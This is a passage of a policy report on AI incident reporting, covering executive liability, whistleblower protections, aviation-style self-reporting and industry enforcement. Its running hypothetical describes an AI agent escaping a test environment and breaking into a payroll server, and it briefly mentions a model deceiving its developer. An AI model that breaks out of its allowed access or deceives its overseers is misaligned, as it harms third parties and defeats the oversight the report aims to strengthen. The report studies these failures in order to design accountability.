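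Part 21 avoids several weaknesses of the frontier AI laws. It covers near misses, because a defect is reportable if it *could* create a substantial hazard. Companies must keep their evaluations for five years, including those that found nothing to report, so an inspector can check whether they dismissed a fault too easily. They must also state in their purchase contracts that Part 21 applies, and post the rule in the workplace.

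The nuclear deadlines in Part 21 are a poor model for AI. A company has 60 days to evaluate a fault, counted from "discovery", which Part 21 defines as completing the document that first identifies the fault. A company can therefore gain time by writing the fault up slowly. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, so Part 21 would have given it until 11 October just to finish its evaluation. It sent its much-criticised email on 10 September, a month before that deadline.

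The word "knowingly" also gives an officer a reason to prefer not to be told about problems. Part 21 deals with this by requiring the company to tell her within five working days, but if the company doesn't, she has a good defence. Under the British test, she would be asked why she had set up a system in which nobody told her.

It would make sense for an AI law to impose a moderate penalty on executives who fail to take reasonable steps to ensure incidents are reported, and a severe one on those who knowingly stay silent.

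### Joe Sullivan and the hidden breach at Uber

Prosecutors can sometimes charge an executive who hides an incident even if no law designated that executive as answerable in advance. Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach, and Sullivan testified to the agency about the company's data security.

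In October 2016 hackers broke in again, by much the same method, and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as security research and did not mention that they had taken any data. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who find and report flaws.

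Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement but kept it from Uber's general counsel. He then approved new statements to the FTC claiming that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

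In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a serious federal crime and concealing it. He could have gone to prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

Sullivan appealed for three years. The federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld his convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. *Ex-Uber Exec Takes Data Breach Conviction To High Court* (Berg, 2026) reports that he then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree over what kind of conduct is criminal. The docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows that the government opposed the request, and the *Order List* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows that the justices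 denied it on 29 June.

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court didn't decide whether he was right, because Uber admitted that it had such a duty and Sullivan had wilfully caused Uber to break it. An AI executive could be guilty in the same way if she wilfully caused her company to withhold something it owed a federal investigation. Telling Kalanick didn't help Sullivan either, because reporting upwards doesn't protect an executive who goes on to mislead the authorities.

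The court also held that the agreement with the hackers did not turn their break-in into authorised research, because they needed permission when they got in. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't make a break-in lawful by paying the victim to sign a paper calling it a joint security test.

Obstruction and misprision would still miss many concealed AI incidents. The obstruction charge required a federal proceeding already under way. The misprision charge required a completed felony, and an AI agent's break-in may not be a crime committed by anyone. An executive who hid such a break-in before any investigation began might have committed neither offence, so prosecutors would need a specific reporting duty.

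### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

The case against Timothy Brown, security chief of the software maker SolarWinds, ended very differently. Russian state-sponsored hackers had used a SolarWinds product to get into US government agencies and other customers, and the company disclosed the hack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, the first time it had sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*.

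The SEC accused SolarWinds and Brown of securities fraud and control failures. Its amended complaint, quoted in NYU Law's *SolarWinds Corporation*, alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and misleading statements about them. Much of the SEC's evidence came from inside the company, including presentations in which Brown had warned that security was weak.

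In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case. He found that the SEC's claims about how SolarWinds had described the hack relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a statement on the company's website had misrepresented its security for years, and that Brown knew it.

No court decided whether that claim was true. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but in November they asked him to end the case instead. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing doesn't explain what changed. The SEC gave up all its claims and can't bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of its discretion, so the outcome doesn't establish that security officers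 are safe from such suits.

The lawsuit still made people in the industry fear that security officers would stop writing down weaknesses if the SEC could use their candour against them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. This is a serious objection to holding named executives answerable at AI companies, where a frank memo about an insecure test environment may be the only warning anyone gets.

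### Telling concealment from a poor disclosure

Sullivan knew about a particular breach, tried to stop others from finding out, and gave false information to people who were entitled to the truth. The surviving claim against Brown concerned a general description of SolarWinds' security, and the company had disclosed the hack. If Brown knew the description was false, that would also be dishonest, but it isn't the same as hiding an incident.

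An investigator can start by comparing what an executive knew on a given day with what she told outsiders that day. If they don't match, the investigator can then look for an act that kept the truth hidden, such as deleting logs, drafting a misleading contract or telling a colleague to keep quiet. A mismatch without such an act is often just a bad report.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia wrongly reported no evidence of access to credentials. This case is harder because outsiders can't tell from the email alone whether the people who approved it believed it. If they did, the email was a poor disclosure, and a prompt correction should have settled the matter. If one of them had already read a log showing the stolen credentials, it was a false statement.

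Honest mistakes are less likely if the first report separates what the company knows from what it is still checking. The reporting rule should state that a frank internal warning is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, though an investigator could still use the warning to prove that an executive knew about an incident and lied.

### Who is answerable under current AI rules

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to naming an executive. Its signatories must assign responsibility for managing serious risks, including the response to serious incidents, to suitable members of senior management. At least one other executive, who does not also run research or products, must support and monitor that work. The company describes this arrangement in the safety framework it gives the AI Office.

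The Code assigns responsibilities within the company but attaches no personal penalties to them. If the executive in charge of incidents hides one, the AI Office can fine the company under Article 101, but not the executive. Any discipline is up to the company, which may have wanted the incident hidden.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe its internal governance practices, but doesn't require the developer to name the person responsible for reporting. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The state has since rewritten much of the act to resemble California's law, and the act doesn't take effect until 2027.

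China penalises individuals through its general cybersecurity rules, which also cover AI companies that run online services. Companies must appoint someone responsible for cybersecurity. Under reporting rules in force since November 2025, if reporting an incident late or concealing it leads to serious harm, both the company and the responsible individuals face heavier punishment. The authorities can reduce or waive their liability if the company took reasonable precautions and reported on time. An AI reporting law needs a similar arrangement, but China's rules apply to cybersecurity incidents and might not cover a model that deceived its own developer.

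Some companies have named an officer voluntarily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company rewrote in February 2026, gave a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the job of receiving reports of possible breaches and promptly telling the board about those that posed a serious risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 left final decisions on risk to the chief executive or someone he designates. Neither document set a penalty for an officer who fails in the role. The White House Accord adds a board committee, but the British regime was meant to replace that kind of shared responsibility.

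### Proposals for criminal and personal liability

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new crime that only a company could commit. Prosecutors would need to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe adapts this from a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

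Slabe argues for a new crime because ordinary corporate crime requires a human with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating a company's AI like an employee, so that the AI's conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then make no difference to its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. He also rejects criminal liability without any defence, because convicting a careful laboratory would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. However, he thinks a regulator could impose liability for a missed reporting deadline without proving anyone's state of mind.

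The proposal would do little by itself to make companies report. The crime requires harm, so a company could hide a near miss without committing it. A company that had caused serious harm might also stay silent to avoid a trial. It would help if a company that had hidden an earlier near miss of the same kind could lose the defence of reasonable precautions.

In an article written after the Hugging Face attack, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, urges state and federal enforcers to hold AI executives accountable immediately rather than wait for new laws. She points out that these executives can already be personally liable for unlawful activity. Under Khan, the FTC held an executive accountable in a data breach case. Its 2023 order against the alcohol delivery service Drizly also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Like the NCAA's show-cause order, it applies to his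 later jobs, requiring him to set up a security programme at any future company of a certain size where he holds a similar position. But Khan doesn't identify which law an executive breaks by not reporting an AI incident, and the Sullivan case suggests that existing offences cover only some failures to report.

US courts can go further and convict an executive who did nothing wrong personally. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which senior officers were guilty of violations they had not committed and need not have known about. An officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. John Park, who ran a national supermarket chain, was convicted over a rat-infested warehouse in Baltimore even though he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted.

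Park's fine was $250. Liability without fault is easier to defend when the penalty is that small, and it might suit an executive whose company files a report a few days late. It would be unjust to imprison her on the same basis for failing to report an incident that an engineer had hidden from her.

### Scapegoats and reluctant candidates

In an extreme example of the scapegoat problem, the jury in *Dotterweich* convicted the company's president but couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty. A developer could appoint a head of incident reporting with a grand title but little money and no access to test logs, then dismiss her after the first scandal. Uber's case raises a similar doubt because prosecutors never charged Kalanick, whom Sullivan had told about the agreement with the hackers.

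Naming more than one person reduces this risk. Some respondents to the British consultation warned that if regulators cut the number of senior manager roles too far, the remaining managers would carry a disproportionate share of responsibility. An AI law could name both the reporting officer and the chief executive. The officer would be answerable for deciding whether to report, and the chief executive for giving her the staff, access to logs and authority to file without anyone's approval.

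Formal responsibility can also become an empty procedure. Kierans and colleagues, who consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI, cite research that found formal compliance procedures in Japan had allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A signed statement of responsibilities could hide the same habit, so a regulator should occasionally check it against the incident desk's records.

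Good candidates may refuse the job if one missed alert could end their careers. It is hard to say how many would, but British banks have filled similar roles for ten years under a standard that penalises carelessness. An AI company can pay more for the risk and cover the officer's legal defence. Lawmakers can help most by making clear what the officer must do to avoid liability. The table applies this to Halden AI, which has named a reporting officer under such a law.

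| What happened at Halden | Reporting officer | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer hid the break-in, although the reporting system was sound | No penalty | No penalty |
| The officer let alerts pile up and told nobody she was short of staff | Moderate fine | No penalty, unless the problem was obvious |
| The officer asked for staff in writing and the chief executive refused | No penalty | Moderate fine |
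| The officer knew of the break-in and did not report it | Heavy fine and a ban from similar roles | No penalty, unless he knew too |
| The chief executive told her not to report, and she reported anyway | No penalty, and protection from retaliation | Heavy fine and a ban |
| The chief executive told her not to report, and she obeyed | A lighter fine, or none if she comes forward before investigators ask | Heavy fine and a ban |

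Halden would still owe its own penalty whenever a report was late or missing. If the officer resigned, the chief executive should take over her responsibilities until Halden appointed a successor. Otherwise, the company could leave the post empty when it most wanted to avoid reporting.

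## Protecting employees who report

Suppose Halden AI adopts a strict duty to report and changes nothing else. The researcher who left a test environment open to the internet could then lose her job whether or not she reports it. Staying silent would breach her contract, but reporting would mean admitting to the mistake that let the agent out, and in most of the US her employer can dismiss her for almost any reason.

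An employee who reports an incident needs protection from retaliation, and also from punishment for any mistake of her own that she reports. The new AI laws protect some staff from retaliation. The best model for protecting staff from punishment is aviation, where for about fifty years pilots who report their mistakes have been promised limited immunity.

### Employees under California law

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She may disclose information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules on transparency and incident reporting. According to the text in AGORA, she may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over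 her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish her for the disclosure or enforce a contract that forbids it.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the phrase could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, so a researcher may not know whether she is protected before she reports.

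Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any whom the report accuses.

The channel has two weaknesses. An employee may use it if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The act also doesn't stop a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a dozen people knew about the test.

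The act protects employees more strongly once a dispute reaches court. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from reporting.

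A dismissal in January 2026 shows why the burden of proof matters. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee who had to prove her employer's motive would often lose. However, SB 53 might not have helped her, because concerns about child safety in a product probably fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

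The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer. A lawsuit for damages is the more serious threat.

### Staff whom California leaves out

Employees without risk duties can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to correct the problem about something she reasonably believes breaks the law. SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework binding, so an accountant at a large developer is protected if she reports to one of them that the company has ignored its framework.

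SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and those who report a breach of the act even if it hurt no one. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* therefore goes too far in listing the act as offering no protection before harm occurs. The act's real gap is that it doesn't protect warnings about dangers that are legal and less than catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count as catastrophic.

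Halden's payroll break-in falls close to that gap. Nobody was hurt, so it probably wasn't a critical safety incident, and Halden broke no reporting rule by keeping it quiet. To be protected, an engineer who told the attorney general would have to argue that she reasonably believed the break-in violated hacking law. She might well succeed, because her belief only has to be reasonable, but she shouldn't have to depend on that argument. A reporting law should protect every report that it or the employer's own rules require.

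Contractors have neither protection unless a court decides that they are employees. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed contractors from the bill, although the governor's expert panel had recommended including them. Staff at outside testing companies are in the same position.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had these rights, more of them would use the rights unfairly, and that the laboratories worried about their trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable for leaks to newspapers, but SB 53 protects only disclosures to the authorities and inside the company. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal trade secret law already lets a person give secrets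 in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. The paper also found few examples of whistleblowers who had revealed trade secrets.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to send complaints through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

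### Europe and the federal bill

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, the people it protects include contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for someone else's report. The working relationship must be under EU law, so an engineer on a Californian contract in San Francisco doesn't qualify.

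A person can report to the company, to a public authority or to both at once. Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the company or the authority fails to act, the person may go public and keep her protection. She may also go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 has no equivalent provisions for going public, so a covered employee who tells a journalist about an imminent danger has no explicit protection under the act.

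The directive takes effect through national laws, which may lag behind it. Germany planned to amend its whistleblower statute to cover AI Act breaches, according to CMS's *AI update for employers*. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The AI Act's exemption for testing raises the same uncertainty, which affects the employees who run the tests.

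The AI Office has a reporting tool for anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can anonymously send documents, follow their case and answer questions. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

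Companies that signed the Code of Practice also promised, in Measure 8.3, not to retaliate "in any form" against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if she has reasonable grounds to believe it. Examples in the measure include dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile workplace. The promise covers "any person" who learnt the information through work for the company, so it could include contractors and staff outside Europe.

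The Code's measure on retaliation may be weaker than the firm commitment Kodama and Chen take it to be. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) includes an extract in which the measure presents not retaliating as an example of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could cite retaliation as evidence that a company had broken the Code, but an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't sue over that breach.

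The US has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

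| Law | Who is protected | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees with risk duties | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act |
| California Labor Code | Any employee | A suspected breach of any law |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, applicants and former staff | A suspected breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific danger |

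The federal bill would close most of California's gaps, but such rights can take years to enforce. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing employee who filed a retaliation complaint under the equivalent aviation law. The Labor Department's investigation took nearly four years. Another three passed before lawyers took his testimony, and he died by suicide before he finished giving it. Wilson and colleagues recommend letting a whistleblower go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days.

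### Whether AI company staff trust their channels

In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them indefinitely from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

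In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators. That same month, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute.

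Such agreements can deter employees from reporting even when the law would override them. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government reporting channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". It is hard to prove in court that a poor performance review or a move to a duller project was retaliation, and SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after the employee links the harm to her report.

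A few quotations from people who chose to answer can't show how common these fears are, and several of the paper's authors work for groups that support whistleblowers. One of those groups, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), has since opened a larger survey to staff at six frontier laboratories and plans to publish a report, but no results have appeared so far. AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of people who raised concerns about AI companies. It says anonymous disclosures through journalists far outnumbered public ones in the most recent year. AIWI counts only cases that became known, so successful internal reports are missing.

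Outsiders can't check most companies' whistleblowing channels. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported soon afterwards that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. It also criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a dispute went to court.

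In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report and OpenAI's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI hasn't said what the information was, so outsiders can't judge whether the researchers were exposing a danger. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, nevertheless treats the dismissals as evidence against self-policing.

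SB 53 does not list outside safety organisations among the recipients of protected reports, so it gives no clear protection to an employee who takes even a well-founded warning to one. Companies could reduce this risk by naming an independent body that staff may consult in confidence.

Employees would often use good internal channels. *Call on AI companies* reports that three-quarters of award recipients in the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations. The internal route had failed in these cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

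### How aviation protects people who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

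The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake sends NASA a report with her name on it. NASA's analysts may phone her with questions. They then remove her name and other identifying details, and send back a stamped strip that proves when she reported. If the FAA later discovers the violation from another source, it can still record that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if all of these are true:

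- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that she was unqualified
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the past five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

FAA rules forbid the agency from using the report itself against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports to the authorities without removing the names.

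Many airlines run a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. An employee reports to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and, usually, the union. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA takes no punitive action and the airline agrees not to use the report to discipline her. She may have to retrain, and she loses her protection if she doesn't. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

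NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and it sends out alerts about hazards such as confusing charts or badly designed procedures. The reports are less useful for measuring how often problems occur, because nobody verifies most of them and a pilot who thinks the FAA noticed her mistake has the strongest reason to file. A rise in reports about one runway may mean the runway has become more dangerous, or only that pilots are talking about it.

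Denmark's aviation reporting rules are closer to what an AI law would need. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for aviation staff and punished those who didn't report, but gave immunity to those who reported within 72 hours. The immunity didn't cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. The Danish air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase suggests that controllers had previously left many incidents unreported, but it doesn't prove that flying became safer. Because the duty and the immunity were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown.

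These schemes can also fail. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 when the company and the union couldn't agree on protection from discipline. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's loose guidance had left the airline programmes open to abuse and that the agency wasn't analysing their reports for national trends. Researchers at an AI company that copied the committee would mostly have no union to appoint a member, but they could elect one.

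Aviation's exclusion of accidents from its reporting protections would also suit AI companies badly. The exclusion makes sense where a separate agency investigates every crash, but at an AI company, an engineer who accidentally released an agent would lose protection if it did any damage, which she can't control.

### Error, risky habit and recklessness

David Marx, who helped bring aviation's approach into hospitals, distinguishes human error from risky habits and from recklessness. He would console people who make errors, coach those with risky habits and punish only the reckless. The misconfigured test at Halden could have resulted from any of the three.

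Suppose the researcher makes an error, picking the wrong network from a menu where the isolated and open networks have nearly identical names. The psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing that day. If so, punishing her achieves nothing, and Halden should rename the networks.

Now suppose the rules require a two-hour isolation check, but her whole team skips it because nothing has ever gone wrong. She has drifted into the same habit and no longer sees the danger. Halden should retrain her, but also ask why her manager tolerated the shortcut and whether the check could take ten minutes. Time pressure, which Irregular's chief executive blamed for the failures in its tests, tends to produce such habits.

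In the third version, a colleague warns her that an agent escaped through the same network the day before. She understands the warning and runs the test anyway to meet a deadline. That is reckless, and reporting the break-in the next morning shouldn't protect her from discipline, though it should count in her favour.

All three versions could lead to the same break-in, so the damage is a poor guide to blame. The hardest cases to judge are those between habit and recklessness, because they depend on whether she recognised the risk. A panel that includes another researcher is more likely to judge this fairly than a manager who may have encouraged the shortcut.

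### Whether immunity excuses the careless

Critics of immunity fear that people will take less care if a quick report spares them the consequences. Aviation's rules limit this risk. The FAA can still record the violation, immunity excludes anyone with a violation in the past five years, and an airline can insist on retraining. Someone who reports also gains nothing by being careless, since she still has to explain herself to her colleagues.

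The objection is stronger when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, so an AI company should keep a record of accepted reports and let only the review panel see it. An employee who left a network open for the third time in a year would then have their duties changed, even if each mistake was honest.

Anonymity can also hinder an investigation, because investigators can't question someone they have no way to contact. NASA's system avoids this by being confidential rather than anonymous, so its analysts know who the person is while they still have questions. The AI Office's inbox lets investigators question people who stay anonymous. A person who wants immunity for her own error must eventually identify herself, but with something like NASA's stamped strip, she can wait until she needs to prove that she reported.

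Removing names from reports protects employees less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual test might identify the company and even the team. Companies should use confidential reports only for near misses, because if an agent has broken into somebody's server, the victim and the regulator need to know whose agent it was.

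### Safe harbours for companies

A safe harbour is easier to defend for an engineer than for a company. An engineer may lose her career over one honest mistake, whereas the company chose to run the test, can pay for the damage and needs some penalty to keep it careful.

Companies can misuse schemes that waive penalties for violations they report themselves, as Southwest Airlines did in 2007. In March that year it told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme spared airlines a penalty if they stopped the violation at once. Southwest said it had stopped flying the uninspected aircraft, but it kept flying them for days, and an FAA supervisor let it. Two FAA inspectors exposed this to Congress, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

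Some AI proposals would protect companies in return for even less. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers who publish technical documentation about their models from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their products. It would still allow claims for recklessness. But publishing documentation is different from disclosing an incident, and a professional's client who was harmed by a faulty product could lose the right to sue its developer.

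Supporters of safe harbours reply that companies will tell regulators very little if every report becomes evidence for a lawsuit. Congress addressed that concern in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which protects the report but not the underlying facts. Regulators generally can't base a penalty on information that they obtained solely from a company's report, and a court can't admit the report as evidence. Investigators and victims can still obtain logs and emails that exist independently of the report. Companies and regulators will argue about whether information came "solely" from a report, but those disputes are a smaller problem than immunity for the incident itself would be.

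An AI law could give this protection to the first report of any incident, but waive all penalties only for near misses. For incidents with a victim, cooperation credit is enough. If Halden reported the payroll break-in on time, the haulage firm could still use Halden's logs to sue. If Halden ran the test again on the same open network, it would lose protection for the second incident.

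## Who should enforce the duty: employer, industry body or state

Somebody has to investigate when a report is late, false or missing. A developer can do this through its own managers and auditors. An industry body can do it under rules its members have accepted, and a government agency can do it under a statute.

Suppose Halden's engineer deletes the logs of the payroll break-in, resigns and joins a rival laboratory. Halden can search its backups and question her former colleagues, but it now has little power over her, and it is unlikely to penalise itself for letting her delete the logs. California's attorney general can subpoena Halden's records, but he can't make the engineer incriminate herself, and SB 53 gives him no power to bar her from her new employer's logs. An industry body could bar her from them if both laboratories belonged to it and had agreed to apply its penalties.

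| Power | Employer | Industry body | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel records and testimony | From current staff, who risk dismissal if they refuse | From members and their staff, if they have agreed to it | By subpoena, but individuals may refuse to incriminate themselves |
| Penalise the firm | No | Fines and expulsion, within limits the members accept | Fines and court orders |
| Exclude a person from the industry | Only from its own staff | Only from member companies | Yes, if a statute allows it |
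| Hear appeals | An internal panel | Its own appeal panel, and an agency if a statute provides for one | A tribunal or court |

The employer can reach the evidence fastest, but it also has the most to hide. An internal audit team can reduce this conflict of interest a little. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out options for such a team. The team could check logging, monitoring and incident response, and a company could staff it internally, share the work with outside specialists or outsource it completely. Auditors who answer to the board could open a sample of ignored alerts and trace what happened to each internal report. They would still depend on the board to act on what they found.

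### Why FINRA can bar a broker

US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, and FINRA requires the people who do that work to register and pass exams. More than 600,000 people are registered. If FINRA bars one of them, no member firm may employ her, which rules out almost every firm that might want to hire her. She can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

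AI researchers don't need to register with anyone, so at first an industry body could regulate them only through their employers, much as the NCAA regulates coaches through universities. Each member company would require its staff by contract to answer the body's questions, and would promise to apply any penalty the body imposed.

An agreement among competitors not to employ certain people also risks an antitrust lawsuit. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker and refused to tell him why. The US Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, because nothing in the securities laws justified excluding him without a hearing. FINRA has a good defence against such suits because the SEC supervises it closely. A body that the laboratories set up by themselves would lack that defence, so it would need to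 give people notice, reasons and a hearing. It should probably also ask Congress for an exemption before it barred anyone.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants and their control-room operators, but it can also ban other workers for deliberate misconduct. In 2005 it banned Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear work it regulates for five years for giving false information about the cleaning of a corroded reactor. His supporters said that the plant's owner had made him a scapegoat. The Commission could enforce the ban because it regulates every employer that could have hired him for such work.

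An AI statute could copy this by forbidding large developers to put a barred person in charge of incident reports, logs or test environments. Researchers would not need a licence. An industry body could later keep a register of the people in those jobs, so that it knew whom to question and could keep jurisdiction over them for a few years after they left.

Registering every AI researcher would go too far. Most never handle an incident, and the paperwork would burden universities and small companies that pose little danger. Requiring a licence for research that people mainly write up and publish would also provoke free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

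### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a FINRA-like standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. The body would be a self-regulatory organisation or public-private partnership under federal oversight. Independent experts and open-source developers would sit on its board, and the industry would provide most of its funding.

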